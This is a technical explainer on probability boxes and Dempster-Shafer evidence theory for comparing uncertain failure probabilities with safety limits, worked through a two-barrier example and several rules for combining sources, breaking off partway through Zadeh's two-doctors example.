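# Probability boxes and evidence theory for judging uncertain risks against safety limits

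## Judging an uncertain risk against a limit

Probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer evidence theory are two closely related ways of calculating with probabilities known only within bounds. Engineers use them in safety assessment, where a rule often limits the probability or frequency of harm and an analyst must judge whether a system stays below that limit. With plenty of data, the analyst can estimate the probability and compare it with the limit. But data are often scarce because the system is new, the failure is rare, or nobody can test the whole system. Both methods then express what is unknown as bounds and carry them through the calculation, and the analyst compares the resulting bounds with the limit.

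Take a hazard that causes harm only if two barriers both fail on demand, meaning at the moment the system calls on them. Barrier 1 fails with a probability somewhere between 0.01 and 0.04, barrier 2 with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The limit on harm is 0.001 per demand. If the barriers fail independently of each other (a large assumption, since a shared power supply would break it), the probability of harm is the product of the two failure probabilities. Here is that product for four choices of values, all of them inside the intervals:

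| Choice | Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 | Probability of harm | Limit of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest values | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | met |
| Midpoints | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.00075 | met |
| Slightly above the midpoints | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.00105 | exceeded |
| Highest values | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | exceeded |

The inputs support any probability of a harmful event per demand from 0.0001 to 0.002. Over a million demands, that means 100 to 2,000 harmful events, and the limit allows 1,000. The evidence therefore doesn't determine whether the system meets the limit, and a single best estimate omits this uncertainty. An analyst who reports only the midpoint result would pass the system with a risk a quarter below the limit. A colleague who picks slightly worse values would fail it, and the evidence favours neither choice. Using the worst value for every input doesn't settle the matter either,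 because the evidence doesn't show that the system is that bad.

### Probabilities and exceedance curves

People use the word "probability" for two things. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) call the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, a frequency, and a numerical measure of somebody's state of knowledge a probability. The limit in the example concerns a frequency, one harmful event per thousand demands in the long run. An engineer who is "90% sure" that a barrier meets its specification is stating a probability in their sense. Most of the engineering literature uses "probability" for both, so it helps to check which one a given number is.

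Harm can also vary in size, and a single probability then does not describe the risk. A cumulative distribution function gives, for each value x, the probability that a quantity is at or below x. An exceedance curve gives the remaining probability, that the quantity is above x. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a page of the university's online textbook, builds an exceedance curve from two mutually exclusive accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 0.01 per year; the other kills 100 and has a probability of 0.001 per year. A year without deaths therefore has a probability of 0.989. The cumulative distribution starts at 0.989 for zero deaths, rises to 0.999 at 10 deaths and reaches 1 at 100. On the exceedance curve, the probability of any deaths is 0.011 and the probability of more than 10 is 0.001.

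The expected number of deaths in this example is 0.2 per year. It would also be 0.2 if the large accident were twice as likely and the small one never happened, which most people would regard as a different risk. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick reject the slogan that risk is probability times consequence and treat the whole curve as the risk.

A regulator can draw the limit on the same graph. TU Delft describes a petrochemical store on soft ground in Tokyo Bay, whose owner had to convince the regulator that an earthquake was sufficiently unlikely to spill the contents into the water. The project team plotted the calculated risk beside the risks of existing engineering works, assuming that society accepts those risks. In the two-barrier example, harm has only one size, so the curve reduces to a single probability and the limit line to the number 0.001.

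### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose barrier 1 is a relief valve with a fixed but unknown probability of failing on demand. Whether the valve opens next time is a matter of chance. This is aleatory uncertainty, variation from chance that remains however much anyone learns about the system. Doubt about the failure probability itself is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity or about the system, which more information could reduce. Ten thousand tests of the valve would reduce the width of the interval for the failure probability from three hundredths to a few thousandths, but whether the valve opens on the next demand would still be a matter of chance.

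A fixed but unknown parameter is the standard case of epistemic uncertainty, but not the only one. Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004), in *Challenge problems*, add poorly understood physical processes and fault sequences that the analysts left out. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, treat epistemic uncertainty as a property of the analysts and aleatory uncertainty as a result of how the system behaves. How a quantity is classified can depend on the question. The failure rate of one installed valve is a fixed number, but if the plant draws a valve at random from a mixed batch, differences among the valves also add chance variation.

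Exceedance curves show chance and lack of knowledge separately. If the two-barrier system's true probability of harm is 0.0001 per demand, the chance of at least one harmful event in 1,000 demands is about 10%, and the chance of more than one is about 0.5%. If the true probability is 0.002, those chances are about 86% and 59%. Every value in between has its own curve. The shape of each curve reflects chance, and the spread between curves reflects lack of knowledge.

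Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, worked this out for a coastal dike, which fails when the waves push the blocks on its face outward harder than the blocks press inward. Wave height and steepness vary with the weather, so the analysts described them with probability distributions. They had only intervals for eight other quantities, which were the four parameters of the wave distributions, the density and thickness of the blocks, the slope, and a factor for the model's error. They drew 10,000 random combinations of the eight values, added the 256 combinations of interval endpoints, and simulated ten million pairs of wave height and steepness for each combination. This produced 10,256 curves and a set of failure probabilities, where a conventional analysis would have reported one probability. Kaplan and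 Garrick had made the general point in 1981 that "it takes a whole family of curves to fully communicate the idea of risk."

### What a uniform distribution adds to an interval

Analysts usually get back to a single curve by putting a probability distribution over each interval. When nothing favours one value over another, many choose the uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to parts of the interval of equal length. They justify this choice by the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace.

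Assuming a uniform distribution adds information that the interval does not contain. An analyst who writes "between 0.01 and 0.04" for barrier 1 makes no claim about where in that range the value lies. An analyst who writes "uniform between 0.01 and 0.04" claims that the average is 0.025 and that a value above 0.03 has a one-in-three chance. If the analyst does the same for barrier 2 and treats the two unknown values as independent, the probability that the product exceeds 0.001 is 26%, so the system has about a 74% chance of complying. No test, maintenance record or expert supplied that figure, and it depends on the scale. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly over the logarithms of the same two intervals, as is often done with small failure rates, the 26% falls to 11% and the chance of compliance rises to 89%. A regulator who required 80% confidence in compliance would therefore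 fail the system on the first calculation and pass it on the second, although the evidence is the same.

In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) reports asking risk analysts on a mailing list for the product of A, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and B, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, with no further information. About two-thirds of the 55 respondents gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third proposed giving A and B uniform distributions and running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for A and B and multiplies them. The simulation produces more results near the middle of the range than near its ends. Ferson objects that nothing in the question justifies this concentration, since the product could be 0.2 every time.

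In his next problem, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and B follows a known distribution with a median of 5. With a uniform distribution for A, the simulation gives a product of A and B below 1.0 about 15% of the time, but the true frequency could be as high as 50%. If a product below 1.0 meant an accident, the simulation could understate the accident rate by a factor of more than three.

The same thing happens with a short list of possibilities. Sentz and Ferson describe a system failure that any of three components might have caused. An expert on component A gives a probability of 0.3 that A caused it. The principle of insufficient reason splits the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C precise probabilities of 0.35 each even though the expert knows nothing about either.

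Ferson grants that the uniform distribution may still be reasonable for somebody who wants to represent a single underlying number. He directs his criticism at calculations whose results people will read as frequencies. If the 26% is read as a degree of belief, it does not mean that a quarter of such systems break the limit. Kaplan and Garrick go further and write that with insufficient data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." The camps disagree about whether a claim of compliance may rest on a number whose only source is the analyst's choice of distribution. The gap between 26% and 11% is a good reason to doubt that it may, at least where the choice of scale decides the verdict.

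### Where the methods came from

Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, mention suggestions that the idea of bounding probabilities goes back to George Boole in 1854. They credit evidence theory to work by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976. Shafer argued that people often cannot use a body of evidence to distinguish among several underlying states, and that a theory of uncertainty should account for this. Evidence theory does so by assigning shares of the evidence to sets of values as well as to single values. Researchers in computer science and artificial intelligence studied the theory widely, but statisticians never fully accepted it, and Dempster's rule for combining sources drew particular criticism.

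Probability boxes grew out of numerical computing. In *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, Downs and Williamson (1990) worked with a lower and an upper cumulative distribution that bound the true one. Ferson and colleagues call this pair a probability box, or p-box. Downs and Williamson's algorithms add, subtract, multiply and divide such pairs, and the result is guaranteed to enclose the true answer if the inputs enclose the true distributions. The algorithms also work when it is unknown how the inputs depend on one another. In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) then advised risk analysts to use interval analysis for ignorance and probability theory for variability, within one calculation that separates what the analyst knows from what the analyst assumes.

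Sandia National Laboratories, an engineering laboratory of the US nuclear weapons programme, had a practical interest in methods for judging uncertain risks. Oberkampf and colleagues name reactors, underground stores of radioactive waste and the weapon stockpile as systems whose risk assessments rely heavily on computer models, and a single run of a large model can take hours or days. Full tests were not available to check those models, because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and nobody can observe a waste repository over its intended life. Sandia commissioned surveys of the new methods and in 2002 held a workshop to compare them with traditional ones on shared test problems. Pilch and Trucano (2006), in *Ideas underlying quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU)*, a Sandia white paper on stockpile decisions, insist on separating aleatory from epistemic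 uncertainty. Darby, in *Applications of evidence theory to issues with nuclear weapons*, reports 13 years of work at Sandia applying belief and plausibility, the lower and upper probabilities of evidence theory, to safety and security questions for which the staff could not assign probability distributions.

Elsewhere the methods remain a minority choice. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that started from about 370 publications, Kutej and Rass (2026) find that probabilistic methods still predominate. They criticize many established assessments for reducing uncertainty to single estimates, which show neither the possible range nor the assumptions. Yet they leave p-boxes out of their main classification because, they say, p-boxes fit only partly with the methods common in day-to-day risk management.

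Estimates of risk from AI systems raise the same problem. When a model passes all of a few thousand tests, the results bound its failure rate but don't determine the exact value. For the worst outcomes, such as an AI-enabled attack with mass casualties, analysts have no series of past events to count and must rely on the judgments of experts who disagree.

### The steps of an analysis

An analyst who works with bounds goes through these steps, though not every problem needs all of them:

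1. Write down what the evidence supports about each input, as an interval, a distribution, a p-box or a Dempster-Shafer structure, and add nothing to it.
2. Combine the sources where several experts or data sets address the same input, which includes deciding what to do when they conflict.
3. Carry the bounds through the risk model. In the two-barrier example the model is one multiplication, plus whatever the analyst is willing to assume about dependence between the barriers.
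4. Compare the resulting bounds with the limit.
5. If the verdict is undetermined, find the input whose uncertainty is most worth reducing.
6. If somebody has to decide now and the decision needs a single probability, reduce the bounds to one number by a stated rule.

The order is not strict. Oberkampf and colleagues describe a loop in which the people who use the results may ask for new experiments on particular inputs and a new analysis. They also say that an adequate analysis may predict such a wide range of performance that engineers have to redesign the system to narrow it, a problem that a best estimate could never reveal.

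## Writing down what is known

The two barrier probabilities are intervals, the simplest kind of input, although the statistician Anthony O'Hagan denies that anyone's knowledge is ever that limited. More often an analyst also knows an average, a likely shape for the distribution or a few measurements, and the input should include this information. For example, the repair time of barrier 1 is the number of hours it stays out of service after a failure. This time varies randomly from one repair to the next, and nobody knows its exact distribution.

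### Two curves around an unknown one

A p-box is a pair of functions, a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Both take values from 0 to 1, neither decreases as x increases, and L(x) is never greater than U(x). The p-box stands for every cumulative distribution function F that satisfies

L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x.

The bounds swap for exceedance, so the probability that the quantity is above x is at least 1 − U(x) and at most 1 − L(x).

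An interval is an extreme case of a p-box. For barrier 1's failure probability, U jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.01 and L jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.04, so every distribution on that range fits between them. An exactly known distribution is the opposite extreme, with L and U equal. Analysts can therefore use the same calculation for both kinds of input and everything in between.

### A range and a mean

Suppose the maintenance staff know that a repair never takes more than 10 hours and that the mean is 2 hours. The range alone allows any probability from 0 to 1 that a repair exceeds 8 hours, but the mean rules out most of these values. The share of repairs exceeding 8 hours is largest when each of them lasts barely more than 8 hours and every other repair takes no time. If p is the share of long repairs, then 8p = 2, so p is 0.25. The share could also be 0, for instance if every repair took exactly 2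 hours. The probability of exceeding 8 hours therefore lies between 0 and 0.25.

The same balancing argument gives the whole p-box. For a minimum a, a maximum b and a mean μ:

- Below the mean, L(x) = 0 and U(x) = (b − μ)/(b − x).
- From the mean to just below the maximum, L(x) = (x − μ)/(x − a) and U(x) = 1.

At 8 hours, L = 6/8 = 0.75, so 1 − L is again 0.25. At 1 hour, U = 8/9, so at least one repair in nine takes longer than an hour. If fewer did, some repairs would have to take more than 10 hours for the mean to reach 2 hours.

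Ferson and colleagues point out that these bounds are as tight as possible, but that not every distribution between them has the right mean. For example, the curve L is itself a distribution function, and its mean is 5.2 hours. An analyst who keeps only the two curves loses the information about the mean, so the mean is worth recording for later calculations.

Other facts narrow the box further. If shorter repairs are always more common than longer ones, so that the probability density falls steadily, an inequality that Ferson and colleagues take from reliability theory cuts the upper bound from 0.25 to 0.125. Suppose instead that the staff also know that the median is 1 hour. The range and median alone allow a probability of up to 0.5 of exceeding 8 hours, and the range and mean allow 0.25, so an analyst who overlaps the two p-boxes gets 0.25, which is safe but looser than necessary. Because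 half of all repairs must take at least an hour, fewer can exceed 8 hours without pushing the mean above its known value, and a direct calculation with both facts lowers the upper bound to 0.21.

This assumes that 2 hours is the true mean, not the average of a few repairs, and that 10 hours is the longest possible repair, not just the longest in the log. If the staff can only place the mean between 1 and 3 hours, the upper bound rises to 3/8, or 0.375.

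### A named distribution with uncertain parameters

Sometimes engineers understand a process well enough to know the type of distribution but not its parameters. If the chance that a repair ends in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already taken, repair times follow an exponential distribution. If the mean repair time is μ hours, the probability that a repair takes more than 8 hours is e raised to the power −8/μ. For a mean between 1 and 3 hours, this probability is between 0.0003 and 0.07.

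Without the exponential shape, the same knowledge of the mean gave an upper bound of 0.375. The shape assumption alone lowers the bound by a factor of more than five, but it may be wrong in the tail, where data are scarcest. A repair that has lasted seven hours may be waiting for a spare part, in which case its chance of ending in the next minute is much lower than at the start.

To build the p-box, the analyst draws the distribution functions for the extreme parameter values and takes the highest and lowest curves at each x. Two curves are enough for the exponential distribution. A normal distribution with a mean between 5.6 and 6 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5 needs four, because curves with different standard deviations cross. The left-hand bound uses a mean of 5.6 throughout, with a standard deviation of 1.5 below x = 5.6 and 1 above it.

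If the intervals are certain to contain the parameters and the shape is right, the p-box is certain to contain the true distribution. Analysts often defend a shape with the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many small independent effects is close to normal and a product of many is close to lognormal. Ferson and colleagues complain that risk analysts abuse this theorem. The parts must be roughly independent and none may dominate, so writing a quantity as a sum or a product is not enough to justify the shape.

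### A small sample

An analyst who has measurements can start from them. Ferson and colleagues give 15 measurements of a physical quantity, ranging from 3 to 38. The empirical distribution function S(x), the share of measurements at or below x, describes these 15 numbers completely. But an analyst who uses it for future values assumes that only values already seen can occur.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band allows for the smallness of the sample. It places the bounds a constant distance D below and above the empirical function:

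L(x) = max(0, S(x) − D) and U(x) = min(1, S(x) + D).

D depends on the sample size and the confidence level. For 15 measurements and 95% confidence, it is 0.338. Two of the 15 values exceed 30, a share of 0.13, so the band gives a probability of exceeding 30 between 0 and 0.47.

The band assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that it is continuous, but the measurements must be independent draws from the same distribution. Its guarantee is weaker than that of the range and mean, because only 95% of bands built from repeated samples would enclose the whole true distribution.

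The band also sets no limit on how high or low values can go. With 15 measurements, a probability of up to 0.338 may lie any distance above the largest one. Ferson, Hajagos and colleagues (2005), in *CONSTRUCTOR*, the manual of a program for building such inputs, give this probability as 0.483 for 7 measurements, 0.136 for 100 and 0.043 for 1,000. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.001 would take nearly two million measurements. The band is therefore poorly suited to small limits on the probability of harm, and a run of failure-free tests bounds a single failure probability far more tightly.

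A sample gives sure bounds only when the population is finite. If a plant owns ten valves and has measured seven, the other three could lie anywhere, so either tail could hold a probability of up to 0.3. For an unlimited population, according to the manual, there is no known way to get informative sure bounds without strong further assumptions.

Each measurement also has some error. By convention, a reported 12.21 means a value between 12.205 and 12.215. "Below the detection limit" means a value between zero and that limit, but analysts commonly replace it with half the limit, even though that value was not measured. A p-box can keep each measurement as an interval. U is then the cumulative distribution of the left endpoints and L that of the right endpoints, and the analyst can also widen these bounds by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics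 for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) gives algorithms for the means, medians, variances and confidence limits of interval data.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A list of intervals with a weight on each is a Dempster-Shafer structure. Suppose barrier 1 has ten repair records. Six show only that the repair took at most 2 hours, three that it took between 1 and 5 hours, and one that it took place within a 10-hour shift. The intervals [0, 2], [1, 5] and [0, 10] are the focal elements, the sets that are assigned a share of the evidence. Their shares, called masses, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

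A mass function m gives each set of possible values a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, all the masses add up to 1, and the focal elements are the sets with a mass above 0. The mass of a focal element belongs to the set as a whole, so the 0.3 on [1, 5] is not spread over the hours from 1 to 5, because the records don't show where in that range the repairs fell. Focal elements may overlap, as they do here, and Ferson and colleagues consider this the fundamental difference from an ordinary probability distribution.

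Two sums give the bounds on any statement A, such as "the repair takes more than 4 hours":

- Belief, Bel(A), is the sum of m(B) over all focal elements B that lie entirely inside A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is the sum of m(B) over all focal elements B that share at least one value with A.

| Focal element (hours) | Mass | Entirely above 4 hours | At least partly above 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
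| 0 to 2 | 0.6 | no | no |
| 1 to 5 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 | no | yes |

No focal element lies entirely above 4 hours, so the belief is 0. Two focal elements extend past 4 hours, so the plausibility is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. So the chance of exceeding 4 hours lies between 0 and 0.4.

The two measures are related by Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). The belief that a repair takes at most 4 hours is 0.6, so the plausibility that it takes longer is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, as found above. The beliefs in a statement and its opposite can add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 of the evidence supports neither.

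These bounds describe the ten recorded repairs. To apply them to future repairs, the analyst must either assume that the records are representative or widen the bounds further to allow for sampling error. Masses can also come from experts. In *Multi-Interval Elicitation of Random Intervals for Engineering Reliability Analysis*, Joslyn asks experts for the lowest and highest values, and then for a range for each of those two limits. He uses the answers to build a random interval, which is another name for a Dempster-Shafer structure on numbers.

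### Converting one form into the other

A Dempster-Shafer structure made of intervals converts directly to a p-box. U(x) is the plausibility that the quantity is at most x, and L(x) is the belief in the same statement. U rises by each interval's mass at its left endpoint, and L rises by the same mass at its right endpoint. For the repair records, U starts at 0.7 at 0 hours and reaches 1 at 1 hour. L rises to 0.6 at 2 hours, 0.9 at 5 hours and 1 at 10 hours. At 4 hours, U is 1 and L is 0.6, which gives the same bounds of 0 and 0.4 on the probability that a repair takes longer than 4 hours.

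To convert the curves back into focal elements, the analyst cuts the space between them into horizontal strips at every height where either curve changes level. Each strip becomes a focal element that runs from U on the left to L on the right, and its mass is the height of the strip. For the repair records, this gives masses of 0.6 on [0, 2], 0.1 on [0, 5], 0.2 on [1, 5] and 0.1 on [1, 10]. If the curves are smooth, the analyst approximates them with many thin strips of equal height, typically 100.

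This structure differs from the original because the curves preserve how much mass starts and ends at each point, but not which left endpoint belongs to which right endpoint. Every statement of the form "more than x hours" keeps its belief and plausibility, but these values may change for a range in the middle. For example, the belief that a repair takes between 1 and 5 hours falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Joslyn and Ferson (2004) state in *Approximate Representations of Random Intervals for Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification in Engineering Modeling* that, in general, each structure produces exactly one p-box, but each p-box corresponds to a whole class of structures.

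Converting a Dempster-Shafer structure to a p-box also removes gaps between possible values. Suppose an inspector can tell that a ventilation damper is either less than 10% open or more than 90% open, but not which. A Dempster-Shafer structure can put all its mass on a single set made up of those two ranges. The corresponding p-box covers the full range from 0 to 100%, the same as if the inspector had seen nothing. If the hazard arises only when the damper is half open, the conversion has discarded the evidence that rules out the hazard.

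Ferson and colleagues conjectured in 2003 that the two forms are essentially equivalent for risk analysis, and left the proof for later work. In the two-barrier example, the conversion loses the pairing of endpoints, but this doesn't change the answer if the two inputs are independent, because the probability of harm rises with both failure probabilities and the limit concerns only whether that probability is too high. Where the risk is greatest in the middle of an input's range, keeping the original structure is safer.

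### Two readings of belief

The formulas allow more than one interpretation of a belief of 0.6. In the first, which goes back to Dempster, belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on a true probability that nobody knows exactly. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* explains that every belief function is a lower probability in this sense, although some lower probabilities are not belief functions.

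In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, Smets (2013) defends the second reading. He treats belief as the degree to which the evidence supports a statement, without assuming an underlying probability. Each mass supports a set without supporting any smaller part of it. When new information excludes some members of the set, the mass transfers to the remaining members, which is why the model is called "transferable".

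With a fixed body of evidence, both readings give the same numbers. The numbers differ when new evidence arrives, as Smets shows with the example of an army camp. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard one of the camp's three posts. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or post 2, the second goes to any of the three, and the third always goes to post 1. An attacker who knows these habits but not the officer's choice has a belief of 1/3 that post 1 is occupied, because only the third soldier is certain to be there. Then the attacker sees that post 2 is empty. Dempster's rule of conditioning, the standard way to update a belief function, removes post 2 from each soldier's set of possible posts and leaves each soldier's mass at 1/3. The first soldier's mass now supports post 1 alone, so the belief in post 1 rises to 2/3.

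Read as a lower bound, 2/3 is too high. The attacker must consider every probability distribution that fits the facts. The first soldier might always choose post 2, and the second might always choose post 3. In that case the empty post shows that the officer didn't pick the first soldier, and the chance that post 1 is occupied is only 1/2, which is the correct lower bound.

The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this objection, asking why the sight of an empty post should leave the three probabilities of 1/3 unchanged. Smets replies that his model contains no probabilities for the soldiers' choices of post, so it provides no basis for revising the thirds. He concedes that anyone who assumes such probabilities should use bounds on probability and the updating rule that goes with them. He rejects reading belief as a lower bound and then updating it with Dempster's rule. *Practical Uses of Belief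 Functions* (2013), a survey of the theory, identifies three different models called "Dempster-Shafer theory" and attributes most errors in analyses of Shafer's ideas to confusion among them.

A limit on the probability or frequency of harm makes sense only if such a probability exists, so the lower-bound reading is the natural one for judging compliance. On Smets's reading, a plausibility of 0.4 would not imply that at most 40% of repairs take more than 4 hours, so a regulator could not compare it directly with a limit on that share. However, the lower-bound reading requires the analyst to justify each use of Dempster's rules.

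### Common faults

Analysts often enter a 95% confidence interval as a range that is certain to contain the true value. The calculation is then no longer guaranteed to enclose the true result. With two 95% intervals as inputs, at least one may miss its true value in up to 10% of cases. With ten, the figure is up to 50%. Ferson and colleagues' CONSTRUCTOR manual therefore requires analysts who use confidence limits to state explicitly that they assume the limits enclose the true value. Alternatively, analysts can use a higher confidence level for each input. Two 97.5% intervals will both be right at least 95% of the time.

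Intervals based on judgment tend to be too narrow. Ferson and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's 98% confidence ranges missed the true value 20 to 45% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Experts make this error as well as lay people. Ranges taken from data can also be too narrow, since the largest value in a short record is rarely the largest possible. Sometimes nobody can state even a plausible range. Kutej and Rass call this ignorance and treat it separately from ordinary epistemic uncertainty. If the input is a probability, the analyst can still write 0 to 1. This may make the final bounds too wide to be useful, but inventing a narrower range would make them wrong.

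Finally, software cuts off the tails of distributions. Computers can't handle infinite ranges, and Ferson and colleagues argue that no real quantity has one, so some cut is reasonable, but its position matters. The options screen shown in the CONSTRUCTOR manual is set to cut infinite distributions at the 0.5 and 99.5 percentiles. The piece removed at the top has a probability of 0.005, five times the limit of 0.001 in the two-barrier example. If harm occurs only at values in that piece, the calculation gives a risk of zero for a system that breaks the limit. The analyst should place the cut at a physical maximum, or move it and check whether the conclusion changes.

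## Combining several sources

An input often has more than one source, and the sources rarely agree. For barrier 2 in the running example, suppose source A puts the probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.02, and source B puts it between 0.02 and 0.05. Barrier 1 stays between 0.01 and 0.04, the barriers fail independently, and the limit is 0.001 per demand. The analyst can merge the two sources by any of four common rules:

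| Rule | Barrier 2 | Probability of harm | Limit of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.0008 | met |
| Dempster's rule | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.0008 | met |
| Equal mixture | mass 0.5 on each interval | mass 0.5 on 0.0001 to 0.0008, mass 0.5 on 0.0002 to 0.002 | belief 0.5 and plausibility 1 that it is met |
| Envelope | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.0001 to 0.002 | undetermined |

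The verdict depends on source A. If A is right, the probability of harm is at most 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, regardless of B. If A is wrong, B's interval allows up to 0.002. The rules differ in how far they let the analyst rely on A. Ferson and colleagues encourage analysts to try every available method when describing an input, but not when combining sources. Each rule assumes something different about the sources, and the analyst has to use the rule whose assumption holds, even if another gives a more convenient result.

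### Intersection and envelope

The intersection contains only the values that every source allows. For intervals, it runs from the largest lower end to the smallest upper end, here from max(0.01, 0.02) to min(0.02, 0.05), which leaves the single value 0.02. For two p-boxes,

L(x) = max(L₁(x), L₂(x)) and U(x) = min(U₁(x), U₂(x)).

An analyst who intersects sources must be sure that every one of them encloses the truth. If they all do, the intersection is certain to enclose it too, and the same information supports no narrower result. The sources don't have to be independent, because two true statements are true together wherever they came from. When the sources are expert opinions, they often don't all enclose the truth. Ferson and colleagues remark that wrong opinions may outnumber correct ones in real problems.

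In the running example, two fairly wide intervals produced an exact value because they share only one point. Better agreement would have given a wider result. If B's interval had started at 0.015, the intersection would run from 0.015 to 0.02. If A's interval had stopped at 0.019, the intersection would be empty and there would be no result. So when wide intervals have a very narrow intersection, the analyst should suspect that a source is wrong before claiming precise knowledge.

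An empty intersection proves that at least one source is wrong. If the analyst can't tell which, the envelope is the usual retreat. It runs from the smallest lower end to the largest upper end, and for p-boxes the maximum and minimum change places:

L(x) = min(L₁(x), L₂(x)) and U(x) = max(U₁(x), U₂(x)).

Enveloping assumes only that at least one source encloses the truth. Sometimes the engineering guarantees this. For example, water in a sealed compartment must have condensed there or leaked in, so an engineer who can't rule out either explanation can take the envelope of the two. For barrier 2, the envelope is the original interval from 0.01 to 0.05, so the verdict is again undetermined.

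The envelope is at least as wide as the widest source. If a third expert says that barrier 2's failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the upper bound on harm rises from 0.002 to 0.04, and the evidence from A and B no longer affects the result. Leaving out experts who say they know nothing doesn't solve this, because a very wide estimate has almost the same effect. The envelope can also be too narrow, since every source may be wrong. Ferson and colleagues compare the method to the police at Albuquerque's airport, who arrested 14 people after a disturbance and released all but one the same day. This approach works only if the culprit is among the people arrested.

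### Mixtures

In a mixture, each source has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The mass of any set E is

m(E) = w₁m₁(E) + w₂m₂(E).

For p-boxes, the analyst averages the L curves and the U curves separately, using the same weights for both. For precise distributions, this method is the linear opinion pool, which Ferson and colleagues call perhaps the most common way to combine estimates in probability theory. It produces a result however badly the sources disagree.

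A mixture treats disagreement between sources as variation. Suppose a company runs many plants, with A describing the valves in half of them and B the valves in the other half. The belief of 0.5 then means that at least half the plants meet the limit, and the plausibility of 1 means that all of them might. If a single barrier instead alternated between the two conditions, with half its demands in each, its long-run failure probability would be the average of the probabilities for the two conditions, between 0.015 and 0.035. The probability of harm would lie between 0.00015 and 0.0014, and the verdict would be undetermined.

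If there is one barrier with one fixed failure probability, and A and B disagree about it, the belief of 0.5 is only the weight the analyst gave to A. A weight of 0.8 would make the belief 0.8, so the result comes from the analyst's choice, as with a uniform distribution. Ferson and colleagues therefore restrict mixtures to actual variation, with weights that match how often each case occurs. Sentz and Ferson are less strict and let the weights express how reliable each source is. For judging compliance, the stricter position is better, because trusting a source more doesn't change how often the barrier fails.

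### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two Dempster-Shafer structures by pairing every focal element F of the first with every focal element G of the second. It multiplies their masses and gives the product to the overlap of F and G:

m(E) = [sum of m₁(F) × m₂(G) over all pairs whose overlap is exactly E] / (1 − K)

K = sum of m₁(F) × m₂(G) over all pairs with no overlap.

K is the conflict, the share of the combined mass that falls on contradictory pairs. The rule drops this share and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. In the running example, each source has one focal element with mass 1. The single pair overlaps at 0.02, so K is 0 and the result is the same as the intersection. If A's interval had stopped at 0.019, K would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

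With several focal elements, Dempster's rule can give narrower bounds than the intersection. Ferson and colleagues give an example in which one source puts a mass of 1/3 on each of the intervals [4, 14], [8, 18] and [12, 22], and the other puts 1/3 on each of [8, 18], [12, 22] and [16, 26]. If both sources correctly bound the true distribution, the intersection of their p-boxes allows a probability of up to 1/3 that the quantity exceeds 18. Under Dempster's rule, eight of the nine pairs overlap and receive 1/8 each, but only two of the overlaps extend above 18, so the plausibility is 1/4. A true probability of 0.3 would be consistent with both sources but higher than 1/4, so the bounds from Dempster's rule are not guaranteed to contain the true probability.

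Dempster's rule also requires the bodies of evidence to be independent, which is separate from whether the two barriers fail independently. Suppose two engineers each assign a mass of 0.9 to the statement that barrier 2 fails at most 2% of the time, and leave 0.1 on the full range from 0 to 1. The rule raises the 0.9 to 0.99, because only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the mass stays on the full range. That is reasonable if the engineers ran separate tests, but if they read the same test report, the second opinion adds no evidence and the combined mass should still be 0.9.

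*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalizes the rule by replacing the product m₁(F) × m₂(G) with a joint mass for each pair (F, G). For the engineers with the shared report, the joint mass is 0.9 on the pair of definite statements and 0.1 on the pair of uncommitted ones, which gives the correct combined mass of 0.9. But the analyst has to know how the sources depend on each other. Daniel, a computer scientist in Prague, adds that the original rule needs independent, reliable sources and correctly constructed inputs, and that analysts often cannot verify these conditions.

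### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh's 1984 review of Shafer's book. Two doctors examine the same patient. The first gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The only pair of diagnoses that agree is tumour with tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other pairs contradict each other, so

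K = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999.

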